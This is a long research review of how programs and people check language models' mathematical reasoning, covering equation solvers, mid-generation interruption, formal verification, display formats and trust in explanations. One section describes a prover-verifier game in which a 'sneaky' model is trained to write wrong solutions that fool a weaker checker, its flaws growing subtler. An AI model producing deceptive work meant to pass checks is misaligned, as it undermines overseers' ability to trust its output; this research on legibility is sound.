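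When Gemma 2 2B was told exactly which sum to redo, it still got it wrong nearly nine times out of ten, although a calculator would have corrected every one of these errors. By contrast, Tyen and colleagues found that models improved when they were told where the mistake was. One difference is that Gemma 2 2B had to repeat the same addition with no new information, so whatever caused the first error was likely to cause it again.

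The lack of damage is encouraging, but about half of the steps in this test were wrong. Normally, Gemma got 94% of correctly formatted steps right. At that accuracy, the detector would flag about twice as many correct steps as wrong ones, and the gain would disappear if 6% of those correct steps were made wrong. The experiment had only 22 false alarms, so a 6% rate is still quite possible.

### What correct equations certify

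A complete check of the written equations can show that an answer is correct even if the model didn't use them to reach it. The answer is correct if the equation matches the problem, every substitution and result is right, and the stated answer is the result of the last line.

An incomplete check gives much less assurance that the answer is correct. In the solution that ends in 1,189 dollars, eleven of the twelve checks pass, but the answer is wrong. Correct equations also don't show that the model used them to reach its answer, so they are weak evidence that it would solve the next problem correctly.

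When a line fails a check, the reader knows that the line is wrong but not whether the answer is wrong too. Telling the model to fix that line may leave the answer as it was, or change an answer that was already right. The surest way to make the answer depend on the equations is to have a program calculate it from them and ignore the model's own answer.

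## How much more is caught when a program checks the equations?

A program can use written equations in three ways. It can solve them and ignore the model's own answer, test each equality separately, or check the solution after a model has translated it into a formal language. Solving the equations prevents some errors, while the other two methods check for errors in what the model wrote.

### Solving the model's equations

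In *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers*, He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues (2023) gave Codex three worked examples in which every sentence introduces a variable or states an equation. The prompt's rules included giving each quantity only one name and using every number in the question. A program then passed Codex's equations to SymPy, an algebra library, which calculated the answer.

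The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on ALGEBRA, a set of 222 harder problems from algebra textbooks. Every method used three worked examples.

| Method | GSM8K | ALGEBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 58.9 | 47.9 |
| Codex writes a Python program | 73.3 | 56.2 |
| Codex writes equations, SymPy solves them | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Codex writes equations and states the answer | 22.4 | not tested |

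Without SymPy, the score on GSM8K fell by 47 points, far below the score with plain chain of thought. Codex had to give the answer right after the equations, so the drop exaggerates how badly a model solves equations when it can show its steps. Writing the equations one sentence at a time also mattered. When Codex put the whole problem into a single equation for SymPy, the score was 57.5%.

Equations did better than Python on ALGEBRA because many of its problems have no obvious order of calculation. One problem asks how many apples Bob has now if he will have 13 after Alice gives him 3 and then takes away half of what he has. With a chain of thought or a Python program, Codex tried to work backwards and got 32. With equations, it only had to write c = a + 3 and c/2 = 13, where a is the number Bob has now. Solving these gives the right answer, 23.

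A solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the equations. Given the faulty baker equation t·r·p − k, it returns 1,189 without any warning.

However, a program can check an answer almost perfectly if the equation is right. *Sketchpad* (2026) describes an algebra system in which a small model does the arithmetic and ordinary code checks the solutions, for example by substituting them back into the equation. The checks rejected all 200 planted wrong solutions. They also rejected 185 of 200 runs with one corrupted calculation, and in the other 15 the corruption hadn't changed the answer.

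### Recalculating the sums in GSM8K solutions

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) tested individual equations in ordinary GSM8K solutions by Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose which solutions to train the model on. A program redid every calculation it could find, checked that named values stayed consistent from step to step, and rejected negative or fractional counts of people and objects.

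Of 46,836 solutions with right answers, 34% failed at least one of these tests. About 16% failed the arithmetic test, which allows up to a fifth of the sums to be wrong. This fits the earlier finding that models often reach the right answer despite a wrong line. Zhang applied the tests only to solutions with right answers, so these figures don't show what share of solutions with wrong answers would fail.

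About 22% of the solutions contained no sum that the program could read, and these passed the arithmetic test automatically. Training reduced that share. After five rounds of training on solutions that had passed every test, 11.6% of the model's right solutions had no readable sum, compared with 20.9% after training on all solutions with right answers. The model trained on solutions that had passed every test also scored higher on GSM8K, at 91.0% against 85.8%. So a model can learn to write more of its working in a form that a program can check, but Zhang didn't test whether a prompt has the same effect.

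### Interrupting the model at a false equation

The tests in Zhang's study came after the model had finished. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, tested equations while the model was still writing, so that it could fix a false one before building on it. Their method has four stages:

1. **Extraction.** As the text arrives, a program searches it for completed equations and splits chains such as a = b = c into pairs. It skips definitions and assignments, which it recognises by a single symbol standing alone on one side. It also skips very short claims and equations whose two sides contain different variables, since those usually state a condition to be solved.
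2. **Numerical test.** SymPy calculates both sides and compares them. If the equation contains variables, SymPy tries sample values for them.
3. **Interruption.** If the two sides differ, the program stops the model and deletes everything after the false line. The line itself stays.
4. **Feedback.** The program adds a short message in the model's own voice, and the model continues from there. One such message begins with "Wait", gives the two sides as −0.193147 and 0.140186, and ends "Let me redo that step."

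The message doesn't include the right result or suggest another method. The program interrupts at most three times per problem, and it doesn't interrupt if SymPy can't evaluate an equation in time. The opening "Wait" may help, since Tsui found that adding this word made models much better at correcting their own errors. Elimelech and colleagues didn't test the message without it.

They tried the method on 2,700 symbolic-mathematics problems, with five attempts at each. Accuracy rose for all three models:

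| Model | Unchecked | Checked | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | +1.4 |

Each check took only about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models wrote only 6% to 7% more tokens, mostly to redo steps. An extra round of review by a model would usually take far more computation.

### Coverage times recovery

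The size of the gain depends on how many answers the checker flags and how much the interruptions help in those answers:

gain ≈ share of answers flagged × rise in accuracy among flagged answers

The first factor is the checker's coverage and the second is the model's recovery. Answers that the checker didn't flag were about as accurate as before, so nearly all of the gain should come from the flagged ones. The figures fit this well:

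| Model | Answers flagged | Rise among flagged answers | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 53.1% | 10.2 points | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 41.5% | 6.4 points | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 6.0 points | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Qwen3-4B made the most errors but gained the least, mainly because the program flagged so few of its answers. If the program had flagged as many as it did for Qwen3-30B, and recovery had stayed the same, the gain would have been about 3.2 points instead of 1.4. Asking for explicit equations could raise coverage, but it wouldn't necessarily improve recovery.

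Depending on the model, the program found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the unchecked answers that were wrong. With interruptions, the model reached the right answer in 21% to 51% of those cases. The model might have got some of these right on a second attempt anyway, so the net rise in accuracy is the safer measure.

The program also flagged many right answers. Of Qwen3-30B's unchecked answers, 37.6% were wrong, and the program found a false equation in at most 72% of those, or 27% of all answers. But it flagged at least 53% of all answers, so at least 26% were flagged but right, which is about two in five of the right answers.

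Some of these flags must have been correct, because a model can write a false line and still get the right answer. Others may have been false alarms. For example, √(4x²) = 2x is true if x is a length, but fails the test if the program tries x = −2. In most experiments on self-correction, flagging so many right answers would have lowered the score. It may have done less harm here because the message casts doubt on only one line and gives two numbers the model can check.

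The interruptions mostly helped with problems that a model could already sometimes solve. Elimelech and colleagues grouped problems by how many of four unchecked attempts succeeded, then compared results on the fifth. For Qwen3-30B, 82% of the net gain came from problems it had solved one to three times out of four. A message about a false line can help a model avoid a slip but can't supply a method that the model lacks.

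### What a formalised prompt would add

None of the three models was prompted to formalise its solutions. Their ordinary solutions already contained enough equations for the program to test, as expected in symbolic mathematics, where most of the working is equations.

Solutions to word problems state more of their results in prose. In the plain solution to the baker problem, 17 × 24 = 408 is the only complete equation, and the other two results appear in sentences. The formalised solution writes all three calculations as equations, so a program that tests equalities could check three results for calculation errors instead of one.

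The program would not check the rest of the layout, which is what sets a formalised solution apart from a plain one. It skips assignments, so it would ignore the whole variable list, from t = 17 to p = 3. It would also skip "revenue = (t·r − k)·p", because one side is a single symbol, and the substitution line, because it has no equals sign. If the model wrongly substitutes 53 for k, the next lines correctly calculate 408 − 53 = 355 and 355·3 = 1065, so every equation the program checks passes.

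A program written for the layout could also compare the substituted numbers with the variable list, or substitute them itself so that the model can't miscopy them. It could report any variable that the equation doesn't use. He-Yueya and colleagues gave Codex a similar rule about using every number, but didn't enforce it with a program.

Comparing the list and the equation with the problem text is much harder to automate. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) sorts checks on word problems by whether a program could do them. In its classification, a program could rebuild the equation in many problems and could substitute an answer into an algebraic formula. The program could only "partly" check that the solution used every stated condition where it was needed, because the conditions are in ordinary language.

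### Flagging equations that look wrong

A program can also look for signs that an equation is likely to be wrong. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called EDCIM that does this. Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, turns each word problem into a system of equations. If the program flags the system, a larger model such as GPT-4o receives the problem, the equations and the reasons for the flag, and writes a new system. SymPy then solves the final system.

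One rule checks whether SymPy can solve the system of equations. The other rules use patterns that accompanied errors in a set of labelled examples, and Yang and colleagues report that about 100 examples are enough. Some of these rules count equations, variables or operations, or measure how deeply an expression is nested. Others measure how much Phi-3's answers vary across ten attempts at the same problem.

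These patterns are only weak evidence. A system with many equations may be the correct translation of a long problem. The right and wrong baker equations, (t·r − k)·p and t·r·p − k, contain the same variables and operations, so counting them can't distinguish the two. The model's answers might vary enough to be flagged, but not if it made the same mistake every time.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and on DRAW-1K, a set of 1,000 algebra word problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and, in brackets, the percentage sent to GPT-4o.

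| Method | DRAW-1K | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 75.2 (0%) | 52.2 (0%) |
| Majority vote of ten, solvable systems only | 81.9 (0%) | 61.7 (0%) |
| GPT-4o revises unsolvable systems | 86.1 (13%) | 69.5 (21%) |
| GPT-4o revises all flagged systems | 85.7 (36%) | 74.4 (43%) |
| GPT-4o revises every system | 91.6 (100%) | 84.4 (100%) |

Yang and colleagues report that sending about a third of the problems for revision keeps over 90% of the accuracy of revising all of them. This holds on DRAW-1K, where the figure is 94%, but on GSM8K it is 88%, with 43% of problems sent.

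Those percentages look high partly because Phi-3 already solved many problems by itself. Revising only the flagged systems achieved 64% of the possible gain on DRAW-1K and 69% on GSM8K. If the program had picked the same number of problems at random, we would expect about 36% and 43%, so the flags are informative.

Most of that information may come from the solvability test. On DRAW-1K, the test did slightly better alone than with the learned rules, and it sent about a third as many problems to GPT-4o. Failing the test is also the strongest evidence of an error, since a contradictory system of equations can't be a correct translation of a problem that has an answer. On GSM8K, though, the learned rules added about five points while doubling the share of problems sent.

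The rules raise many false alarms. In one DRAW-1K setting, the program found 75% of the wrong equation systems, but about half of the systems it flagged were right. GPT-4o limited the harm from false alarms. In another setting, it corrected 76% of the wrong systems it received and introduced errors into only 7.5% of the right ones. That ratio of corrections to new errors is much better than models usually achieve when they revise their own work, but GPT-4o could solve 92% of these problems without help.

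When Phi-3 revised its own flagged systems of equations, its accuracy on DRAW-1K was 78.8%, below the 81.9% from a vote among solvable systems. On GSM8K, revising was more accurate than voting, 66.2% to 61.7%.

The details of the feedback had a fairly small effect on accuracy. GPT-4o's prompt included one worked example of a correction, the rules that the system had broken, and suggestions such as using fewer equations. Removing everything except the worked example lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on DRAW-1K and 1.2 on GSM8K. Removing only the worked example lowered it by about four points on each.

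### Translating a whole solution

EDCIM starts from equations, while MATH-VF and VeryTrace translate a complete solution, including its logical steps, so that a program can check more than the arithmetic (Zhou and Zhang, 2025, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*; Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026, *VeryTrace*). In SymCode, the model writes the solution as a program from the start (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025, *SymCode*).

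| | MATH-VF | VeryTrace | SymCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes formal | each statement in a finished solution | the problem's facts and constraints, then each step of the solution | the whole solution |
| Who translates | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | the model solving the problem |
| What a program checks | calculations and logical claims that a model chooses to submit | calculations, references between steps, and some constraints | whether the code runs and passes the model's own tests |
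| Who judges the rest | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | nobody |
| Main gain | 89.5 → 92.4% on 500 competition problems (DeepSeek-V3) | 83.3 → 90.0% on 30 olympiad-qualifying problems (Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking) | 51.6 → 65.0% on 60 olympiad-qualifying problems (GPT-5-nano) |

All three systems return errors to the model for another attempt, so the gains measure detection and correction together.

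In MATH-VF, a model makes the final judgement, but it can send algebra to SymPy and logical claims to Z3, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true at once. When DeepSeek-V3 judged its own solutions, its verdicts were correct for 95.7% of them with MATH-VF and 89.5% with neither translation nor tools. Approving every solution would also have scored 89.5%, because that share of the solutions was correct. MATH-VF's improvement over that baseline is meaningful, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the tools and how much from the translation.

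On GSM8K solutions, MATH-VF did no better than a model that read each solution as a whole. Its F1 score for identifying the first wrong step was 77.2, compared with 80.0 for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Short arithmetic solutions may leave little for the translation to clarify.

VeryTrace provides better evidence about what the program adds. Zhong and colleagues replaced its mechanical checks with judgements by the same model and left the rest of the system unchanged. On the 30 olympiad-qualifying problems, the system then solved two fewer, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, the same as with no checking. On 300 robot-planning tasks, it solved 271 with mechanical checks and 260 without them. Mechanical checks did better in both comparisons, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

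VeryTrace also gives the solving model something close to a formalised prompt. The model has to list the given facts, variables, constraints and unknowns, then write small numbered steps with their premises and any changes to the variables. The researchers chose this layout to make the solution easier to translate, but they didn't compare it with a plain solution, so the layout itself could account for part of VeryTrace's gain over ordinary prompting.

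As a stand-alone checker on GSM8K solutions, VeryTrace flagged 90.3% of the wrong ones and accepted 88.6% of the correct ones. If only 5% of the solutions were wrong, about 70% of those it flagged would be correct.

SymCode relies most heavily on the program. Its prompt tells the model to define variables with their properties, explain each step in a comment, and test the solution against the original equations. If the code fails, the model sees the error message and tries again. Removing these features one after another lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the 60 olympiad-qualifying problems:

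| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 65.0% |
| No second attempts | 61.7% |
| Also no built-in tests | 58.5% |
| Also ordinary Python instead of SymPy | 48.3% |

The first two steps each account for about two problems, and the last for about six. As with He-Yueya and colleagues' equations, most of the benefit came from having a program do the algebra, and less from detecting and fixing errors. On MATH-500, an easier set, GPT-5-nano scored 91.4% with SymCode and 93.4% with a plain chain of thought.

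Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also sorted GPT-5-nano's errors on the olympiad-qualifying problems. With an older method that explores several lines of reasoning in words, 41% were arithmetic mistakes and 34% were faulty logic. With SymCode, 56% were misreadings of the problem and 31% were incorrect uses of SymPy. The SymCode percentages are consistent with only 16 errors, so they are rough. But they suggest that once a program does the calculations, most remaining errors come from translating words into symbols.

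### When the translation is wrong

A faulty translation can hide a mistake. Suppose a solution contains 17 × 24 = 398, and the translating model writes only "rolls = 17 × 24". The program calculates 408 and finds nothing wrong, because it never received the 398. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found similar faults in a set of formal mathematics problems. Some translations left out a condition or simplified the goal, and a model that proved the easier version still got full credit.

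A faulty translation can also lead to an error being reported where there is none. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of an argument about a computer program into logic. The translator sometimes left out a limit that an earlier step had established for a variable. Without that limit, a correct step can look false, and the model then receives feedback to repair it.

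Error messages reveal only some bad translations. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that don't run from those that run but have the wrong meaning, and only the first kind produces a message. The second kind can be common even when all of a model's code runs. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models translated legal questions into code for a logic solver and had up to three chances to fix any code that failed. None of Claude's final code was invalid, but 25.5% of its classifications were wrong.

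Translations into stricter formal languages fail outright more often. Zhou and Zhang also had a model translate solutions into Coq, a language for complete formal proofs. Fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed, because Coq requires every detail of an argument and ordinary solutions leave many out.

A translator that has seen the solution may also change the problem to fit it. If the solution ignores the 35 rolls that the baker keeps, the translator might leave them out of the list of facts, and the solution would then look complete. VeryTrace guards against this by having a model list the facts and constraints before any model translates the solution. On the olympiad-qualifying problems, this two-stage approach solved one more problem than translating everything at once. The gain was larger on simple robot-planning tasks (94.7% against 88.4%).

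With a formalised prompt, the solver writes its own equations, so a program can read them directly and no second model has to translate prose into symbols. But the solver still has to translate the problem into an equation, and formalisation errors occur in that step. A program can detect such an error only if it has a separate account of the problem to compare with the equation.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests translations of advanced mathematical formulas in several ways, some of which could supply such an account. One is back-translation, which turns the formal statement back into ordinary language so that a model can compare it with the original. Given only the faulty baker equation (t·r + k)·p and neutral names for its variables, a model might write that the baker gets 35 extra rolls and sells them all. That plainly contradicts the problem, although the units are consistent and every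 calculation is right. The variable list would have to say "35 other rolls" instead of "35 rolls kept", or the model might guess the intended meaning and describe the equation as if it were correct.

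## Do people find errors more easily when variables and steps are laid out?

Programs are worst at comparing an equation with the problem text, so a person often has to do that check. A layout may affect the person and the model differently. A formalised prompt that lowers the model's score by a point could still be worth using if it lets a reader catch more of the remaining errors. A layout could also improve the score but make the reader careless.

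### Four displays of the same solution

The most direct test comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write solutions to GSM8K problems, some with planted errors, and randomly assigned 125 students to see them in one of four formats:

- Ordinary text: paragraphs that include formulas and calculations.
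- Interactive text: the same content in separate blocks, which the reader steps through with buttons.
- Code-like: one line per step, each of which sets or updates a named variable.
- Graph: boxes for the given numbers and the results, with lines for the operations that connect them.

Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps, with no time limit. One solution was correct. The other nine each had a different kind of error: calculation, counting, a wrong value from the problem, a contradictory step, a missing step, invented information, unit conversion, a wrong operator or a confused formula. The student had to judge whether each solution was correct and, if not, identify the wrong step.

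| Format | Judged correctly | Named the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three new formats were significantly better than ordinary text on both tasks. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports a significant overall difference in time, but it gives the same test statistic for time, for judging and for naming the step, which is almost certainly a copying error.

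Unlike ordinary text, the new formats all put the problem beside the solution, listed the key variables with their values, and gave each variable its own colour. The list resembles the one in a formalised prompt and may account for much of the gain, but no group saw the list without the other features.

### What symbols add

The closest comparison for symbolic notation is between the code-like format and interactive text, which share the list, the colours and the side-by-side display. Students using the code-like format scored 1.9 points higher on judging and 0.8 higher on naming the step. With about 31 students per format, 1.9 points is only six more correct judgements out of 310, and the difference is not significant. Notation also wasn't the only difference between the formats, because the interactive text appeared one step at a time and the code all at once. Both formats contained formulas,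 so the comparison can't show what adding equations to a solution would do.

Spreadsheet researchers have tested named variables more directly. A spreadsheet formula can refer to a cell by its position, such as B7, or by a chosen name, such as RollsKept. Many experts recommended names, expecting them to make formulas easier to understand. McKeever, McDaid and Bishop (2009), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Impact of Named Ranges*, had 21 computing students correct a spreadsheet that used 152 names. The students fixed 44% of the formula errors, whereas accounting students in an earlier experiment had fixed 63% in a version without names.

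Because the two groups differed in training and 152 names is a lot, McKeever and McDaid repeated the test with random assignment and only 12 names in *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Debugging Performance?* (2010). Students corrected 59% of all errors with names and 66% without. The difference was borderline significant, with fewer than 30 participants. A later paper on the same research, *Effect of Range Naming Conventions on Reliability and Development Time* (2011), reports that names didn't make people faster or more reliable at writing formulas either.

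One explanation is that the reader has to check both that the formula uses the right name and that the name refers to the right cell. Some students in the first experiment also seemed to stop checking a formula once they saw that its first name was correct. The baker's equation requires the same two checks, because k has to be the right variable to use there and has to equal 35. But the extra effort is probably smaller, because a formalised solution lists its definitions just above the equation, while Excel keeps them in a separate menu.

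### Nine wrong solutions for every right one

In the experiment with four formats, a student who rejected every solution would have judged 90% of them correctly, which is better than the average for any format. We therefore can't tell from the judging scores whether students were reading carefully or were just suspicious. Finding the step that contains the error is better evidence, because a student can't do that through suspicion alone. The new formats also had a larger lead on that task, at 13 to 19 points.

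The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms because each student saw only one correct solution, giving about 31 such judgements per format. If 25 of 31 students accepted the correct solution, the true acceptance rate could be from about 63% to 92%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but say a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they thought would be too tiring.

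The results for each kind of error have the same problem. If a layout helps people by letting them compare lines, it should help most with wrong values and missing steps. But the four formats didn't differ significantly for any of the nine kinds, including those two and calculation errors. The new formats scored higher on most kinds, but each student saw each kind only once, so a format would have needed a lead of roughly 20 points for the difference to be significant. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit extends across error types, but their data would fit equally well with a benefit limited to a few of them.

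### Faster checking, fewer errors found

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result from a balanced experiment in *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought). They had models repeat each question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts in the solution. The marks appear as coloured highlights, so a reader can match, for example, a 35 in the solution with the 35 in the problem.

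Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, with up to two minutes per answer. The questions came from GSM-Symbolic and a reading-comprehension set. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
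| Wrong answers detected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, students took a quarter less time, but their error detection fell by 17 points. Given how much individual students varied, that drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on right answers could be.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice because models are usually right. If 50 answers in 1,000 were wrong, readers without highlights would, at these rates, catch 36 errors and wrongly reject 201 right answers. With highlights, they would catch 27 errors and wrongly reject 147 right answers. They would make more correct judgements overall but miss nine more errors, which is a worse result if the purpose of checking is to catch errors.

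Zhou and colleagues borrowed their colour coding from this work, yet their students found more errors with it. The task may explain the difference. Students who have to name the wrong step must read every line, and those who keep finding errors have reason to stay alert. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

A highlight shows that a number came from the problem, but not that the solution uses it correctly. For example, all four values in the faulty baker equation t·r·p − k would have matching colours.

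### Do explanations make wrong answers more convincing?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five conditions with 25 people in each:

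| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. This fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but it is too harsh on the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest when people saw arguments for and against, but the drop was seven points, or about seven judgements in 100, and could easily be chance.

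People accepted fewer answers of both kinds when shown the summary than when shown the long, untidy reasoning it came from, so these results don't show that tidiness itself creates misplaced trust.

More worryingly, participants' feeling of understanding was clearly a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The feeling of understanding may not have caused the mistakes, since people who already believed an answer may have rated its reasoning more generously. Whether the written steps reflect the model's computation is a separate question.

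None of these explanations used a formalised layout, and school arithmetic is much easier to check than an entrance exam. Researchers could also add a request to a formalised prompt for the best argument that the model's equation doesn't match the problem, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can judge, instead of prescribing a layout. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They first trained a model on grade-school problems, rewarding it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator became slower and less accurate at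 judging its work.

The alternative was a game played over several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do.
3. The verifier trains again, with the new solutions included, which makes it harder to fool.

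The main human test collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged the original model's solutions, and the trained model solved many more problems than the original. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

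The sneaky solutions also came to contain fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones. In a pilot, ten people judged them less accurately from round to round. Participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed. One of the paper's two main examples of a sneaky flaw is a formalisation error, the kind that laying out variables and steps exposes least.

Dividing the work between two models may avoid the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), one model solves the problem and a second rewrites the solution for a checker, keeping the same answer. On problems like those in GSM8K, the solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a version of the older method. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on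 people, and a neat rewrite might make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Diagrams for long solutions

A reasoning model may write a hundred steps for one calculation, too many for most people to check line by line. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for such cases. A model identifies which earlier steps each step relies on. The tool then uses web searches to check facts and Z3, the program MATH-VF also uses, to check logic. A diagram marks suspect steps in red and draws arcs to the later steps that depend on them.

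In one session, a mathematics student used it on a 97-step calculation. She followed the red path back from the final answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

On 13 solutions with human labels, ReasonDiag found an average of 80% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. A plain GPT-5 prompt found 66% of the wrong steps, and 43% of the steps it flagged were wrong. About 44% of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from errors spreading through the diagram, since one misjudged step can make every step that relies on it look wrong.

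Sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate errors. However, Chen and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors the users found, and the entrance-exam experiment showed that feeling helped can be weak evidence of being helped. Some users also had to think hard to work out why a flagged step was wrong. Z3 rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, so a layout that states its variables and conditions might reduce false alarms, but Chen and colleagues tested only ordinary reasoning.
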